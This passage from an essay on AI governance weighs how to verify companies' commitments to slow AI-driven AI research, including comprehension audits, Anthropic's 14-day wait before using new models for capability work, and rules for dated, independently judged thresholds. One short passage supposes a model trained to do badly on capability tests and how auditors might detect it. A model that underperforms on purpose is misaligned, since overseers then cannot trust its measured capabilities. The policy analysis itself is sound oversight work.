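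Only a government can demand evidence from an unwilling company and then stop a training run. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing that would cover automated research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) says critics are likely to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In November, Amodei added that governments should be able to block releases and internal training through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that contested judgement calls look unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but still preferred them to leaving the decision with the companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that a government could also use subjective assessments to punish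 a company it dislikes, which is harder to do with a numerical limit that applies to everyone.

Prediction platforms hold no grudges, but they also have no power to investigate, so they can settle whether OpenAI has announced an automated researcher but not whether it has one. A panel appointed by both sides can rule on evidence that they would not make public. For a bet between two people, such a panel is probably the best judge, as long as the company agrees to show it the logs.

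For a company's threshold, it makes sense for embedded evaluators to gather the evidence and for an agency or panel that the company can't dismiss to decide whether it has been crossed. The company would publish its own view on the same day, so that any disagreement is visible.

### Comprehension audits

Approval records don't show a judge how much people still contribute. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026 would test this directly:

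1. Auditors inside the company choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training recipe. They choose some at random and others because the records suggest that nobody looked closely at what the AI produced.
2. They study the work before telling the people responsible, and then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
3. For perhaps 90 minutes, the staff explain the design, the code, the decisions and the results. At least one of them has to give an adequate answer on each important aspect. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can.
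4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. Staff can appeal to a review board, but any restrictions stay in force meanwhile.
5. After a failure, the company can't release or internally use anything that depends on the work until the staff understand it. A unit that keeps failing loses its right to release anything.

The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If staff would fail on a quarter of projects, the chance that 17 random audits find no failure is 0.75^17, or less than 1%. If they would fail on only 5%, 17 audits would find no failure about 42% of the time, and the auditors would need 90 audits to be 99% sure of finding at least one.

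There is some evidence that people are reviewing code less closely. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in more than 2,000 open-source AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing fewer comments per line than in early 2024: 36% as many on code that showed traces of AI, and 46% as many on code that didn't. But regular contributors were also submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more code. That is still a problem for anyone who counts their approval as oversight.

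Comprehension audits would make the Beijing statement's "explicit human approval" much easier to check, since an engineer who can't explain a change has only formally approved it. They would not measure speed, because a company whose staff understood every change could still double its pace. Nobody has tried one at a frontier company yet, and the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues suggest would not commit the company to stopping any work.

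### How the consequence affects the verdict

Christiano confirmed that he had lost the Olympiad bet. Losing hurt his reputation slightly and meant changing his forecasts, so he had little reason to dispute the result.

A company that has promised to halt research when progress doubles could avoid halting without saying anything false if the evidence were as open to interpretation as METR's estimates of Anthropic's pace. It would only have to prefer an analysis that put its progress below the threshold.

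Halting puts a company at a disadvantage mainly because its rivals don't halt. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even six weeks is a large part of a lead. Anthropic also has new shareholders to consider, having raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, as reported by Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. They may tolerate delays, since the share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day Anthropic announced its own. But that delay was short, and shareholders could easily react differently to an open-ended halt.

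Amodei wants the law to block the training or use of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to rules that let companies proceed only if there is a convincing argument for safety. Nobody knows how to make that argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the decision would rest on judgement. Everyone involved would also be under pressure to continue. Westover expects companies to go on as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". The same could happen with any threshold for self-improvement that depends on a word like "likely".

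Exceptions give a company something else to judge in its own favour. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a company should set itself a speed limit and follow it unless doing so would put the company behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". The exception is reasonable for a company acting alone, but most companies probably think their competitors are less cautious.

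A law that gives every frontier company the same duty removes most of the competitive disadvantage, at least within one country. To discourage false statements, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to report how they use their computing through a channel with penalties for misreporting, such as their financial disclosures. They expect chief executives would then check the figures more carefully to be sure they weren't lying. Missing evidence can also count against the company. In a comprehension audit, if the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work stops just as it would after a failure.

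Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the AI laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doesn't think liability is enough, because "the incentives do not line up". A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Another way to avoid a disputed verdict is to tie the duty to an event that happens anyway. On 18 November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that people were calling for companies to "pace" AI when nobody knew what that meant. Twelve days later, Amodei proposed a waiting period during which a company could not use a new model to improve future ones. It would start whenever the company trained a significantly more capable frontier model, whether or not anyone agreed that AI was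 improving itself.

Amodei proposes the wait as a way to separate ordinary uses of AI in research from full RSI. He suggested that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could increase substantially. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, and that period could grow over time. The new model can be used immediately for safety and security work. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the company's steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

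The wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. In a 60-day wait, staff do work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so the company loses 10 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, it loses 30. The rule therefore delays research only a little if self-improvement is weak and much more if it is strong, which is why the AI Futures Project thinks even sceptics might accept it.

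Forecasts of the total delay range from weeks to months. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. It uses the AI Futures Project's model, as Lifland did, so its result is not independent support. All these estimates fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped in September pacing might add.

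Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice, but wants a longer one, as well as an early pause in AI research and an international agreement. In August the AI Futures Project had suggested letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is much harsher. If six more generations of Claude lead to an AI that nobody can control, and all progress stops during each wait, Anthropic's promise would delay that AI by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure is 37 days, less than half that, because progress doesn't stop during the waits. Häggström's main complaint is moral. Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do, and he argues that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so.

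Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. Someone who shares Häggström's estimate of the danger won't be persuaded. But Häggström's argument is about how large the duty should be, and even a much longer wait would need a clear starting point and a way to check it.

Anthropic's fourteen-day wait is also short for the testing that could take place during it, since it contains ten business days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk.

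### "Frontier", "use" and "improve"

Anthropic's promise covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If this means the whole industry's frontier, a company slightly behind its rival never has to wait. If it means the company's own best model, the company can avoid waiting by improving in small steps. For example, if "significantly" more capable means 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a company could make five upgrades of 2 points each and gain 10 points without ever waiting.

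annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, closes this gap by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, so the third upgrade would be covered. A company that wrongly claims a model isn't covered would pay a penalty. It might still train a model to do badly on the tests, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on research tasks and seeing what it can really do.

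The starting date can also be disputed, because companies save many versions of a model during training and could put an unfinished one to work. Under annawang's rule, the company files a hash of each version (a short fingerprint of its exact weights) with an auditor, and the wait for that version starts on the day of filing. The auditor could allow early use of one named version in an emergency, for example if it was needed to stop another model already doing damage.

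"Use" is hard to define because a new model can help with research indirectly. For example, it might write training data for last year's model, which then does the research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) mentions a version of the rule that would deal with this. It limits the models that do research to the ability the company's models had a set number of months ago, rather than limiting their age. The retrained old model would then be too capable to use. A company could also pay an outside firm to run the new model and send back the results, so the ban has to include work that the company buys.

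None of these measures helps if the company has unmonitored chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a rule delaying internal use needs audited records of nearly all the company's computing, because the company could otherwise move prohibited work to the unmonitored part.

"Improve" is the hardest of the three words to define. Anthropic's promise excludes the new model from research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so what counts depends on the work's purpose. A team could sincerely call a project safety research and still discover a better way to train models. Dean and Larsen would instead count any work that improves capabilities, though they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose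 of pacing?*, point out that counting everything an AI company does would be simple and robust. They prefer a narrower definition so that companies can still use their computing power for safety, but in doubtful cases they would rather include harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

Their preference seems right for a 14-day wait, because a safety team doesn't lose much by using the previous model for two weeks. Wrongly making that team wait nine months could hold up important safety work. A longer wait therefore needs more careful exceptions, and companies will have more to gain from stretching them.

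### Rules for changing a criterion

Medicine has dealt with moving criteria for longer. Suppose researchers test a useless drug on 20 unrelated outcomes, such as blood pressure and days in hospital, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, so researchers who choose their main outcome afterwards can usually report that the drug worked. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials unless the researchers registered their plans before enrolling the first patient. Researchers may still change a registered plan, but the registry keeps the old text and the date.

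#### Date every version and keep the old ones

Companies can do the same with their thresholds, and Anthropic already does. This may prevent very little, but it helps others detect unannounced changes. In 2015 and 2016, the COMPare project at Oxford University checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. COMPare could find these cases only because the original plans still existed. Old versions are useful if somebody compares them with the verdict, so the judge should have to state which version applies.

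#### Give reasons before the results

Researchers can change a trial's main outcome honestly if they haven't yet seen which patients did better. An AI company is arguably never in this position, because its staff see new results every day, but it can come close by applying each change only to models whose training starts afterwards. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to judge the models in its August report by the April wording. The verdict might have been the same, but nobody could have suspected that it resulted from the July wording.

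#### Report the old and new criteria side by side

For a year after changing a criterion, the company could publish the verdict under both the old and new wordings. This makes reports longer and may confuse readers. If the old criterion has stopped working, for example because every model gets full marks on a test, the company can say so and give the last useful result. Otherwise the extra work is small, because the evidence is mostly the same. Anthropic could have reported both verdicts for the entry-level threshold it deleted in February. If the verdicts differ, the stricter duty should apply until the judge has accepted the change.

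#### No change by an interested party near the line

"Near" also has to be defined numerically. For a threshold of 2, it could mean any central estimate above 1.5. Once an estimate passed that level, the company could still propose a change to the criterion, but only a judge with no stake in the outcome could approve it. The same rule would apply to critics. Forecasting sites have the same problem when a question's author also bets on it, as Helm-Burger did in his GPT-5 market.

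The best objection is that people often discover a criterion's faults only when they are close to meeting it. A company stuck with a bad rule may also abandon the whole policy. But a company with a good reason for a change should be able to persuade an independent judge, and a panel could have considered Anthropic's reason for the July change within a few weeks. Changes that make a threshold easier to cross need less protection and could take effect at once. Amodei's proposal for the law already goes some way in this direction, since it lets an agency lengthen the wait.

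His company's own 14-day wait would be a good place to try these rules. Anthropic could publish dated definitions of "frontier", "use" and "improve", and say what result would lead it to lengthen or drop the wait. It still has time to do this before it pretrains its next model, which it has put off until at least January.
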